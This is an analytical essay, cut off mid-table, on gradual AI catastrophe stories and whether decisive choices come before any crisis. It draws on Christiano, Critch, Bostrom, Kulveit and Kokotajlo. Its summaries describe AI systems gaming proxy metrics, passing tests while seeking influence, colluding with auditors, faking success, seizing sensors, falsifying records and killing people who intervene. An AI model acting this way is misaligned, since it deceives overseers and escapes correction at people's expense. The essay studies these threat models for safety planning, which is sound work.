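# Early Preparation as the Decisive Choice in Slow AI Failure Stories

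## Slow AI failure and the claim about timing

A slow failure story describes an AI catastrophe in which people lose control of their future through many gradual steps, with no single moment of takeover. Paul Christiano, who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, published a widely discussed one, *What failure looks like*, in 2019. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) presents a related hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, and its title has become the usual name for that process.

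These accounts share the mostly unstated idea that the decisive choices come early, before anyone faces an emergency. If that is right, it matters a good deal for what governments, AI companies and researchers should do now. The idea is also easy to believe for bad reasons, because acting early sounds wise for almost any problem.

### An example

Suppose a health insurer trains an AI system to handle claims. (The case is invented, but most of its steps have counterparts in the published stories.) The insurer cannot easily measure whether its customers get the care they need, so it scores the system on the number of complaints, which it can count every week. At first complaints fall because the system pays simple claims within minutes. Once those easy gains run out, the system learns through further training to lower the count in other ways, such as making small, quick payments to the people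 most likely to complain, or using an appeals form that most customers abandon halfway through. Complaints keep falling, though nobody at the company asked for these methods.

Rival insurers see that costs have fallen and customers seem happier, so they buy similar systems. Firms that keep human claims adjusters have to charge more, and they lose customers. After some years, hospitals have rebuilt their billing around the automated systems, colleges have closed the courses that trained adjusters, and the regulator ranks insurers by complaint rates. Then a doctor shows that seriously ill people have been going without treatment. Everyone may agree that this is terrible and still be unable to reverse it. An insurer that switched off its system alone would go out of business, and a regulator that made all of them switch off at once would leave millions of patients with nobody to process their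 claims.

One broken insurance market is not a catastrophe for humanity, but the slow failure stories describe similar failures in policing, investment, legislation and defence at the same time, with AI systems that are far better than people at finding ways to change a metric.

In a sudden takeover, by contrast, a powerful AI system catches its makers by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Firms and governments can cause a slow failure by following their ordinary incentives, without such a leap in AI ability or a plot by any machine. The distinction is not always sharp, since in the second half of Christiano's 2019 story, influence-seeking AI systems turn a long slide into a rapid breakdown.

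### The basic terms

The complaint count is a *proxy objective*, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives everyday examples such as test scores for education and step counts for health. A proxy can work well for years, because it usually tracks the real goal until someone optimizes hard for it. People over-optimize proxies even without AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, cites CompStat, a crime-tracking system whose figures affect US police officers' pay and promotion. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80 percent, while officers in interviews put the real fall at about 40 percent. (Clarke took the numbers from a podcast, so they are better as an illustration than as a measurement.) Christiano's concern is that machine learning widens the gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals,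 because it can try an enormous number of strategies for improving whatever measure it is given.

*Intent alignment* means that an AI system tries to do what its operators want it to do. This definition, from Christiano's 2018 post *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, covers the system's motives but not its competence. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges still counts as aligned if he was trying to buy what she wanted.

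It also leaves out everyone except the operator. A system that suppresses complaints is misaligned if the insurer's managers want patients well treated, but aligned if they only want a low complaint count, and the patients are no better off in the second case. This illustrates why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough. Each system can follow its instructions while the economy or the state drifts away from what people need.

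*Competitive adoption* is the spread of AI because firms or states that hold back lose ground to those that do not. The insurers who kept human adjusters are a small-scale example. In Christiano's story, whole countries slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems by February 2026, and found that people had taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. These findings show that AI is spreading quickly, but not that rivalry is the cause or that the users could not stop.

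*Lock-in* is a state in which an arrangement persists because leaving it has become too disruptive. Clarke compares it to electricity. If researchers found that using electricity would eventually make humanity's future worse, he expects that others would propose changes to the grid and try to undermine the study, but hardly anyone would seriously propose giving up electricity. Such dependence is common and mostly harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places the existential concern at a later point, when people have permanently lost the means to change the objectives, rules and authority under which AI operates. People routinely delegate decisions without losing those means.

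A *crisis* is the stage at which harm is visible and widely recognised as an emergency. Patients in the example went without treatment for years before the doctor's report, but the crisis began with the report, when the harm was recognised. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) thought crisis research had left the idea of a "creeping crisis" ill-defined, and set out to define it in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. The term refers to a threat whose potential for disruption people do not fully understand, so much of a creeping crisis happens before there is a crisis in the ordinary sense. The examples in the Swedish Defence University's *Imagining the consequences of creeping crises* (2021) include climate change and drug-resistant bacteria.

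*Early preparation* covers the research, institutions, rules and standards that people put in place before that stage.

### When harm becomes visible and when it becomes unavoidable

The claim about timing depends on keeping two dates apart. One is the date on which harm becomes visible enough to move people to act; call it V. The other is the date after which they can no longer do much about it; call that U. (U depends on who "they" are, since all the insurers together can do things that one insurer cannot.) Between seeing a problem and fixing it there is also a lead time, L, in which people have to agree on a remedy, build it and wait for it to take effect. A response that begins with the warning succeeds only if

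V + L < U.

Suppose the doctor publishes in year eight, training a new corps of adjusters takes five years, and the last hospitals able to work without the automated systems lose that ability in year ten. The remedy then arrives in year thirteen, three years too late, even though the warning came two years before the harm became unavoidable. Expecting to see the failure coming is therefore little reassurance unless we also know roughly how long the fix would take.

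There are reasons to expect V to be late. Christiano thinks there may be no particular point at which people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really will be getting richer for a while. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the same risk in armed forces, where human control could decline so subtly that nobody notices until it is gone.

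But V can also be early without helping. In Christiano's 2021 *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people are frightened while they still understand the automated economy well enough to shut it down. No country will do so alone, because its leaders expect to become militarily irrelevant if the others carry on. The obstacle is L, because negotiating a joint halt takes longer than the world has.

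Preparation can change any of these quantities. Better measurement of how much influence people still have would make V earlier, developing a remedy in advance would shorten L, and limiting dependence would delay U.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the view is this:

1. People's influence over the outcome shrinks as the adoption of AI proceeds.
2. No warning will be both clear enough and early enough to prompt action in time.
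3. The remedies take years to build.
4. Enough is known now to build the right ones.

Therefore the decisive choices come before any crisis, and present effort should go to preparation. A choice is decisive if it changes the chance of catastrophe more than choices made at other times.

This argument is a reconstruction, since the stories mostly imply it and do not defend it as a whole. In the closest thing to a direct statement, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that near-term choices may put humanity on a track that leads inevitably to the erosion of its values. Christiano comes close to disowning the conclusion. He ends his 2021 story by saying that he did not choose one in which alignment work done in advance is particularly valuable, and he expects a huge amount of such work during the transition itself, some of it by AI assistants.

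Even if premises 1 to 3 are true, they show only that waiting is dangerous. They could also hold if nobody knew what to build, in which case early effort would mostly go into the wrong things. The conclusion that preparing now is good also requires premise 4, which the stories support least. Kulveit and colleagues concede that no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, although they think intervention is currently possible. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

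There is a related tension between premises 1 and 4. How much good a choice does depends on how much influence the person making it has and how well they know how to use it. Influence falls as adoption proceeds, but knowledge grows, because people learn what AI systems actually do by living with them. If those were the only factors, the best time to act could easily be somewhere in the middle. The lack of a timely warning and the long lead times move it closer to the start.

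A useful warning shot is a failure bad enough to alarm people and small enough to survive. Christiano points out that a society good at fixing small failures may never have a medium-sized one, so competence in the short run could remove the evidence that would have justified a bigger response. Clarke adds that the first warning shot may already be the catastrophe if change is very fast, and that people may ignore the warnings if it is very slow. He says he is unsure which of these AI will resemble.

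Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the picture behind premises 1 and 2. He argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the risk worse, and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. In the insurance example, doctors and patients' groups would probably have started to resist well before year eight. That seems right, and it means that influence need not shrink steadily. But it does not show that the opposition would win or demand the right thing.

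### Three kinds of preparation

The remedies in premise 3 are of three kinds. The first is work on aligned objectives, which is meant to make AI systems pursue what people want before competition spreads systems that pursue a proxy. For the insurer, this would mean training and testing the system against a measure of patients' health before any rival copied the system.

Institutions and regulation can act on everyone at once, which no single firm can do. The insurance regulator would need its own data on refused treatment, staff who can inspect the systems, and legal authority to make the whole industry change course together. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value is lost by following a rule, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

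Standards are shared technical specifications and tests. If every claims system recorded its decisions in a common format, an outsider could check them, and a hospital could change suppliers without rebuilding its billing. That would make lock-in less likely even if nobody had foreseen the particular harm.

### A strong and a weak reading

The claim that "the decisive choices come before any crisis" can be read strongly or weakly. On the strong reading, later choices hardly matter, because by the time of the crisis people are choosing among outcomes that barely differ. On the weak reading, later choices matter a great deal, but they work only if people prepared beforehand.

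Christiano gave some support to the strong reading in an interview with Filan (2021). He said that once society has handed most of its work to AI systems, it may have no comparably efficient alternative. And if the systems are working against human interests, they may by then control the means by which people would have chosen differently. Clarke's advice fits the weak reading. He says warning shots are only as helpful as the response to them, and recommends setting up institutions that are likely to respond well.

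The two readings imply different spending. On the strong reading, nothing the insurance regulator does in year eight will help much, so the money spent on her emergency powers was wasted and should have gone into the original design of the system. On the weak reading, those powers were among the best uses of the money, along with a reserve of trained adjusters and a rehearsed plan for going back to them in stages. The weak reading also implies that "decisive" somewhat overstates the importance of the early choices, since a well-prepared regulator who then does nothing gets the same disaster as an unprepared one.

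The strong reading requires that people lose almost all their influence before a crisis is visible. The weak reading requires only that remedies take longer to build than a crisis allows, so it is easier to defend. Past cases can help to test both readings. Any late intervention that worked is evidence against the strong reading. It is also evidence for the weak reading if it worked because somebody had prepared for it, but against the weak reading if people improvised it from nothing.

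## Where the stories place the decisive choices

The slow failure stories differ on when people lose their last real chance to avoid catastrophe. Nick Bostrom places it before the damaging process starts, and Christiano places it partway through. In one version of a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, people can still save themselves near the very end, but with terrible losses.

A story shows when its characters could last make an effective choice, but their best opportunity may have come earlier. The insurance regulator might still be able to rescue patients in year eight, even if doing so in year one would have been possible at a hundredth of the cost. None of the sources compares early choices with late ones. A story in which a late choice works is a problem for the strong reading, while a story in which no late choice works is only compatible with it.

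### Before the process starts

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts the ways humanity could lose its future into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Bangs are sudden disasters. In a whimper, civilisation carries on and may even expand, but the things people value gradually disappear.

The whimper Bostrom took most seriously results from competition. Machine intelligences, and human minds copied into computers, could reproduce almost instantly. Some, whom Bostrom calls "hobbyists", would spend part of their resources on activities that people value but that earn nothing. Others would put everything into growth. If property rights hold almost perfectly, the hobbyists keep what they own, and only their share of the total shrinks. If property rights are weaker, the others take the hobbyists' resources as well, and the hobbyists die out.

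Even in the milder case, the hobbyists' share can become small over time. If the two groups start out equal, and the growers expand by 10 percent a year and the hobbyists by 9 percent, the hobbyists hold 39 percent of the total after 50 years and 9 percent after 250. (These figures are an illustration, not Bostrom's.) Minds that could copy themselves in minutes would reach that split much sooner.

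Bostrom writes that such a process could be difficult or impossible to halt once it has begun, and that the only feasible way out may be to prevent it. No later story comes as close to the strong reading. His appendix points to a less strict reading, though. The remedy there is to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing those who have no hobbies. This requires a single agent at the top level of organisation, so that no society can opt out. He calls this agent a "singleton" and says it could be a democratic world government.

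That reasoning doesn't require the singleton to exist before the competition starts. A singleton formed halfway through could tax from then on, provided the hobbyists and their allies still had enough power to set it up. Bostrom also describes his reasoning as a suggestive narrative and not a rigorous proof, so relying heavily on its exact timing would be a mistake.

### During the slide

In the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, late action works for a while. Companies, police forces and legislators each use AI to pursue a proxy, and the proxies start to fail. Investors, for example, own shares in ever more profitable firms but cannot change anything with the money, because their advisers have become good at making them feel that they can. At first, people notice such failures, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. Then the repairs become too complicated for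 human reasoning, so people hand them to a process of trial and error that pursues its own easily measured goal. After that, millions of systems with simple goals resist large reforms.

In this account, the last effective choice comes when people hand over the repair work. The insurance regulator would reach that point long after the insurers adopted the technology, when her staff could no longer tell whether a new measure of patients' health was better than the old one without asking an AI system that had itself learned from such a measure.

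Two comments under *What failure looks like* are relevant to whether that point lies ahead. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, somewhat expected people to solve the first part by default, since they could use better AI to improve their own reasoning. In that case they might never have to hand over the repair work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether the story was about the future, because it seemed to him to describe what was already happening. If he is right, it is too late to act before the slide, and a strong reading that put every decisive choice before it would leave nothing worth doing.

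The second part of *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well, so testers cannot easily distinguish it from one that behaves as intended. At first these systems are useful. Society can catch them only while the people or machines checking them understand more than they do. Eventually, people depend so heavily on automation that they could not recover if many systems failed together, and a war, cyberattack or natural disaster then triggers that failure. Christiano doubts that unaided people could withstand this without a large, deliberate effort to depend less on brittle machines, and that effort might itself be very expensive.

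The last effective choice therefore comes before dependence reaches a certain level, but the post does not say what that level is. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, complained in the comments that he could not tell whether AI would have to control armies before a failure became unrecoverable, or whether control of basic infrastructure would be enough. He also doubted that the failure would follow just because it had become possible. He pointed out that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at the same time, but that this does not make simultaneous coups likely. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, answered that such failures can happen without close coordination, and gave the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves.

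Christiano's 2021 story ends badly even though its characters handle AI better than he expects real people to. He wrote that alignment is also harder in the story, and the outcome worse, than he expects. The characters learn from early mistakes. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and in a war game the defending drones let a city fall while making everything look fine. Each time, people add checks, such as more sensors, auditors for the auditors, and penalties for any success that later turns out to be fake. When it looks like drones could be used for untraceable theft and kidnapping, governments introduce rules that trace each attack to an owner, and those work too.

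All this trains AI systems to make sure that nobody ever reports a problem. That goal is close enough to good behaviour only as long as people understand what the systems are doing. Watchdog systems keep raising alarms, but people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. In the end, AI systems seize the sensors, fill the records with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

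When the automated economy frightened the characters, they could still have shut it down if the rival powers had agreed to do it together. By then, factories, finance and armies all ran on AI. Christiano guesses that the change from a rather strange world to one that AI has transformed beyond recognition takes between 3 and 30 years, and he set the story near the fast end. He thinks a much slower change would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve problems as they arose. He suspects that advance work would be particularly valuable only if AI progressed much faster than in the story, or if people responded much worse.

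### The exchange with Carl Shulman

In a comment on the 2019 post *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's wording misled readers. The news site Vox had taken the scenarios to involve no robot armies, but Shulman said that by that stage every army worth anything would be robotic. Christiano's reply is the most direct statement about timing from any of these authors. He wrote that the first part of the post describes "the last moments where we could have actually done something to avoid doom". In his view, it is far too late by the time robot armies are killing everyone, and a sensible observer would blame the earlier point at which things got out of control.

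He added that those moments could be brief. He wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) in 2050, it is not clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. Later in the exchange, he guessed that roughly a year might pass between things going wrong and the robot takeover.

This exchange only partly supports the strong reading. Christiano thinks choices are nearly worthless once disaster is obvious. But he places the last useful choices midway through the decline, when AI already runs much of the economy and people are still arguing about whether life is getting better. The exchange therefore doesn't show that everything depends on the years before adoption.

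The shortness of the period probably matters more, and it supports the weak reading. A remedy that takes longer to prepare than the period lasts must be started before the period begins, although the choice to use it still comes during the period.

Shulman doubted that there would be much middle ground between recovering control and losing nearly all of it. He argued that if AI systems are fairly well aligned, people will immediately use them to make better-aligned ones and to undo things like the manipulation of Facebook users for clicks. If people can no longer reverse such things, they will keep losing control until they have almost none. He did allow for a patchwork in which AI takes over some countries while others keep control of their systems. A commenter, SoerenMind, replied that the better outcome is most plausible if AI systems produce solutions that people can check, and that human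 supervision would be relatively easy in such a world anyway.

Shulman's argument supports early preparation better than Christiano's remark does, although Shulman did not present it that way. If outcomes split like this, a modest difference in how well people can align AI when the slide begins could determine which outcome occurs. But fairly aligned systems help only if companies and governments choose to use them for alignment work rather than to beat each other, and they make that choice during the slide.

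The exchange also gives a reason not to read too much into the dates in these stories. Christiano told Shulman that in his median outcome people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the failures he finds most realistic are ones where people nearly succeed and the last chance comes late. Someone who expects things to go badly will imagine failures in which people never came close, and the last chance will come early or not at all. Part of the disagreement about timing may therefore come from different levels of optimism.

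### When everyone can see the problem

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several versions of a story called the Production Web. Software companies sell a "management assistant" that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. It can do nearly all of a manager's work, and firms that hold back fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another, until together they can run without outside input. Each company pursues something like maximum production.

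For a long time people have little to complain about, because goods are cheap and plentiful. This also makes the companies hard to challenge in court, since antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers. By the time people are certain that the companies are working against human survival, the facilities are too well defended, and too necessary for daily life, for anyone to stop them. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

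In a second version, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In a third, governments do react by demanding detailed reports from the companies and their banks. But countries with looser rules attract the business and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. When some citizens ask for a shutdown, their governments find that a shutdown would mean civil war.

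The variations are meant to show that the ending does not depend on who takes which step. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so changing the whole group's mind can be easier than changing one person's. Likewise, a firm that refuses the management assistant changes very little, however early it refuses, because another firm will buy the assistant. Only a choice that eases the pressure on all the firms can be decisive, and few people are in a position to make one.

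Critch describes two interventions, both of which he considers valuable and arguably necessary. One is to give AI systems and other agents strong preferences against pushing humans aside, and the other is to lower competitive pressure to a tolerable level through more cooperative arrangements. An otherwise favorable reader review under the post objected that Critch's stories assume too much efficiency, since large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. If the reviewer is right, the web would take longer to close and people would have more time to act.

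*TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023), retells the story with a different ending. In this version, the web begins to do more harm than good at a point the characters can hardly perceive. The change is so gradual that people struggle to act together against it, and eventually it becomes irreversible. Yet at the end humanity still has to decide when and how to stop the web physically. In the best case, people manage to shut it down and then live through decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. In the worst case, they fight the companies, or die before they can organise a defence.

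This is in some tension with a few lines earlier, where the characters cannot stop the companies from operating. Perhaps the point is that law and ordinary management have failed and only force is left. Either way, the strong reading does not fit, because decades of hardship are very different from the end of humanity, and people decide which one they get after the disaster is obvious to everyone. The weak reading fits better, since a society with food reserves and a rehearsed plan would have a better chance of surviving the shutdown.

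Critch and Russell also mention a real case of late repair. In the 2010 "flash crash", trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, and people later reversed the damage. Critch and Russell warn that such repairs may not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful and widespread.

They think regulatory foresight and coordination would have helped, and they take food safety as their model. Nobody can notice the lead in a single meal, but small amounts build up and damage people's mental health, so regulators test food and require legible records without waiting for people to complain.

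### Accounts without a date

The philosopher Toby Ord holds that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment, the point at which humanity failed. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh contrasts this view with her accumulative hypothesis. She uses "decisive" to describe the catastrophe itself, so a slow catastrophe that is not decisive in her sense could still depend on a decisive choice.

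People usually class the smaller harms in her account as AI ethics issues or social risks, but these harms become dangerous when they pass critical thresholds. Preventing only the final trigger would leave society fragile and exposed to the next one. The outcome depends on people limiting the smaller harms or rebuilding society's resilience. It seems to follow that repair could work at any time before the trigger, though people might pass a threshold without knowing it.

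Kulveit and colleagues make a general argument rather than telling a single story with characters. They start from the observation that institutions have served people fairly well because institutions needed people. Workers receive about 60 percent of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it, so an economy that ignored people would have few workers and few customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse an order. As AI takes over this work, institutions stop needing people. People may at first grow richer while their share of influence falls. In the more extreme version, they can no longer afford land, energy and other basics, because AI systems can put the same resources to more profitable use.

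They do not say when it becomes too late, and they list finding the tipping points among the open research questions. One mechanism they describe suggests that the chance to act may start to shrink surprisingly early. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, firms stop training staff for it and students stop studying it, which makes the takeover more likely. Human alternatives can therefore disappear because of a forecast, before any AI system is good enough to replace them.

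### What people lacked

The dates differ because the writers have different views about what was missing. For Christiano, it is alignment, and he presents both parts of *What failure looks like* as the most important problems if people fail to solve alignment. For Critch, it is coordination, though alignment is also necessary. For Kulveit and colleagues, it is institutions that still need people.

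These things run out at different times. In the insurance example, people can fix the system's alignment as long as doctors can judge its decisions and engineers can retrain it. They can coordinate a return to human adjusters until about year ten, when the last hospitals can no longer work without the automated systems. But the industry's need for human adjusters starts to fall when the first insurer buys the software. Someone persuaded by Kulveit and colleagues should therefore worry about earlier dates than someone persuaded by Christiano, even if they agree about how fast AI is spreading.

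Christiano and Critch also disagree about how quickly things would go wrong. In a debate over the Production Web, Christiano argued that keeping people safe and comfortable would cost very little in a fast-growing economy, so firms that ignored human welfare would gain ground too slowly to matter unless alignment turned out to be expensive. Critch answered that advantages too small to alarm a regulator can add up.

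How long the decline lasts depends heavily on the size of the growth gap. Bostrom's hobbyists, who grew one percentage point more slowly than their rivals, took 250 years to fall to 9 percent of the total. With a gap of five points, they would take 50. None of the stories gives even a rough estimate of the penalty for looking after people, so it is hard to say whether the decline would last for years or for generations.

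| Account | Last effective choice | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Before the competition starts, or while hobbyists still have the power to change its rules (implied) | A single authority that changes what competition rewards |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No date, but intervention is possible now | Measuring and protecting human influence over institutions |
| *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* | Before the harms pass critical thresholds (implied) | Keeping smaller harms in check (implied) |
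| *What failure looks like*, first part | Before people hand over the repair of failing measures | Intent alignment |
| *What failure looks like*, second part | Before society becomes unable to recover from a joint failure of automated systems | Intent alignment, and less dependence on brittle machines |
| Christiano's 2021 story | While people still understand the automated economy well enough to shut it down | A joint shutdown, or faster progress on alignment |
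| Critch | Before the web is too well defended and too necessary to stop | Less competitive pressure, together with alignment |
| Critch and Russell | After the harm is plain, at enormous cost | Regulatory foresight and coordination |

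## Points of no return and how influence is lost

The stories disagree about when the last effective choice comes, but nearly all of them assume premise 1, that people's influence over the outcome shrinks as AI adoption proceeds. A story can depict this decline vividly without giving a reason to expect it. The premise is also harder to state precisely than it looks, because influence belongs to particular people and depends on what they know how to do.

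### The date that matters for planning

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people should plan around the point of no return, which he defined as the day on which the people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before milestones such as the first superhuman AI system or a doubling of world economic output within four years. On his view, someone deciding whether to start a doctorate in AI safety would check that it will be useful before the point of no return, rather than before one of those milestones.

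He quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who had said much the same about existential risks in general. Ord's example was climate change, whose effects arrive so late that people could pass the point of no return well before the disaster. Ord recommended focusing on "the time when you can do something about it". In the notation used earlier, this is U, the date after which harm becomes unavoidable.

Kokotajlo sketched three ways of reaching that date early:

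- A superhuman AI agent is still sealed off from the world, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to persuade them of the danger. Their systems may need years to conquer the world, but the only means of opposing them is another unaligned system.
- Many weak, narrow AI systems spread through the economy and begin to speed up its growth. Their abilities improve much faster than safety techniques do, and people are making too much money to accept a slowdown. Those who worried about this wish they had done more research earlier, or built a political movement while the opposition was weaker.
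- AI is not very capable yet, except at persuasion. Public debate has become so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. In a humbler variant, the people working on AI risk fall out with one another or get worse at telling what is true.

The spread of narrow systems is the closest of these to a slow failure story. People in it could still understand and repair the systems, unlike in Christiano's story, but they can no longer win the political argument for doing so.

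Humanity still has the physical power to act in all of these cases. The owners of the sealed agent could erase it, and firms could unplug the narrow systems. But one fairly small group has lost the ability to make this happen. Premise 1 concerns people in general, so Kokotajlo's examples only partly support it. In the insurance case, every legislator might have stopped listening to campaigning doctors by year five, but legislators could still order the whole industry to change course in year nine.

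The essay also gives "point of no return" two meanings. It first defines the term as the day when the group can no longer reduce the risk much, but its conclusion adds the day when the group has significantly less influence than it used to. These days could be far apart. If a group's influence halves every five years, the group has significantly less after five years, but its influence takes about 17 years to fall to a tenth of its original level.

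### The falling ball

Commenting on Kokotajlo's post *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* on the forum LessWrong, Zack M. Davis accepted the practical advice but objected to the concept of a point of no return. He complained that Kokotajlo treated it as a feature of the world, when it exists only relative to a set of possible interventions.

His example was a 1 kg ball in free fall. When does it become too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground? The question has no answer until we know what we can use to stop it. The ball gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so after t seconds its momentum is 9.8t kg·m/s. If we have a net that can hold up to X kg·m/s, the last moment at which it can catch the ball is

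t = X / 9.8.

A net that can withstand 20 kg·m/s has to catch the ball within about 2.04 seconds, and one that can withstand 40 has to catch it within about 4.08. (Davis described the net's limit as a force, but the arithmetic works for momentum.) Davis wrote that it would be strange to treat the deadline as an independent fact and use it to decide how strong a net to buy, because the deadline depends on the net's strength.

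If the ball falls from a tower 100 metres high, it lands after about 4.5 seconds with a momentum of roughly 44 kg·m/s. With the weaker net, nobody can stop the ball during about the last two and a half seconds of its fall, but with the stronger one this period lasts less than half a second. A net that holds 45 kg·m/s can catch the ball just above the ground, so there is no point of no return before the impact.

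Preparation can therefore move a deadline as well as help meet it. Each remedy has its own U and its own lead time L, although the condition for a timely response, V + L < U, treats U as a single date. The latest moment to begin work on a remedy is its U − L. Suppose the weaker net takes one second to make and the stronger one takes two. Work on the weaker net must begin within 1.04 seconds of the drop, but work on the stronger one can begin as late as 2.08 seconds. If the stronger net took three and a half seconds to make, work on it would have to begin within 0.58 seconds, making it the more urgent project. A more powerful remedy allows a later start only if it adds more time to U than to L.

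The same goes for the insurance regulator, whose year-ten deadline applies only to bringing back human claims adjusters. If she can audit the automated systems and force them to pay for necessary treatment, she may not need the adjusters and could still act after year ten. Anyone who says it is too late to prevent an outcome should be able to specify who can no longer prevent it and by what means.

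Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the means of influence people are assumed to have must be realistic. If every physically possible action counted, there would be basically no point of no return, since somebody could always type out the program for a safe superintelligence. In practice, nobody knows what to type, so learning something can restore influence that people seemed to have lost. This is a problem for the premise that influence only shrinks.

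Kokotajlo agreed with almost all of this. He replied that he had tied the point of no return to a "we", a group whose influence could fall drastically, and that most readers already understood it that way. Davis still expected influence in real settings to be too complicated for any usable point to emerge, and thought that if there were one, its existence would be surprising and need explaining. Future historians could date an AI takeover, since it would be a physical event, but when it became too late depends on what else one assumes people might have done.

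Davis seems to be right about the concept, and the point matters more here than in career planning. A student choosing between two plans knows who "we" are and roughly what each plan involves, so Kokotajlo's rule works well enough. Premise 1 doesn't specify the people or the means, so it is easy to agree with and hard to test.

### How far back the decisive choice can go

Davis's second objection is more damaging to the idea of a decisive early choice. If influence has been falling all along, a pessimist should think that most of it was lost before anyone alive today could use it. On this view, some was lost when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment. More was lost in the nineteenth century because no one person combined the roles of Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable mechanical computer, and Samuel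 Butler, who wrote about machines overtaking people. Davis traced the loss back to the ancient Greeks' failure to discover natural selection.

The principle that earlier is better has no stopping point, so the decisive choice keeps moving back until it belongs to people who had never heard of the problem. Part of the mistake is measuring influence only by how much difference someone could make. For planning, influence also has to include some ability to steer the outcome. A Greek philosopher who discovered natural selection might have changed the next two thousand years enormously, but he could not have aimed at safer AI.

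Kokotajlo gave a different answer. He said he had meant to define the loss relative to the influence people have now. Even if they had far more five years ago, the point of no return comes when most of what they have left is gone. This stops the regress. It also suggests a better way to read the main argument, in which the claim that early choices are decisive is a comparison only among choices that someone can still make.

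Measuring from the present has a drawback, however. Suppose a group's influence halves every five years, and the point of no return is defined as the time when it has a tenth of its current influence. Someone who asks in 2020 will place that point in about 2037, and someone who asks in 2026 will place it in about 2043, because it is always about 17 years away. A steady decline gives people a reason to act this year rather than next year, but it doesn't give them a deadline.

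A real deadline exists only if influence falls much faster during one period than before or after it. If a group keeps most of its influence until 2032 and then loses nearly all of it within a year, people estimating the deadline in 2020 and in 2026 will both name 2032. Bostrom's hobbyists lose their share of the economy at a steady rate, so no year stands out as a deadline. Christiano, by contrast, describes a sudden loss, guessing that roughly a year might separate things going wrong from a robot takeover.

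The ball example shows that a smooth process can produce a point of no return. The ball speeds up evenly the whole way down, yet the person holding the weaker net goes from full control to none at 2.04 seconds, because after that the ball would break the net. So it isn't enough to ask whether AI will spread gradually. The remedies people intend to use may also have breaking points, and influence falls sharply once those are passed.

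Kokotajlo allowed that influence might be lost gradually over several years and that the process might already have begun, though Davis thought he treated this as an afterthought. Kokotajlo does not seem to believe that the process has finished. Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* describes him as executive director of the AI Futures Project and presents his *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy proposal for delaying superintelligence. By his own definition of the point of no return, such a proposal would be wasted effort after that point.

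### Fifteen ways for governments to lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) names both the people and the means, as Davis's objection requires. Barnett asks whether major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions on AI development if they came to believe that its risks were unacceptable.

The plan is an international agreement built around a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Governments would gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that undermines the limit, and let rivals verify all this. The plan concentrates on training because it is easier to monitor than the use of a finished model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards.

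Barnett lists 15 pathways by which governments could lose this option, and he rates how easily they could reverse each one.

| Rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse (5) | Continued progress in training methods; new approaches to AI, including running models for longer to get better results; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI models that can spread and survive without human help |
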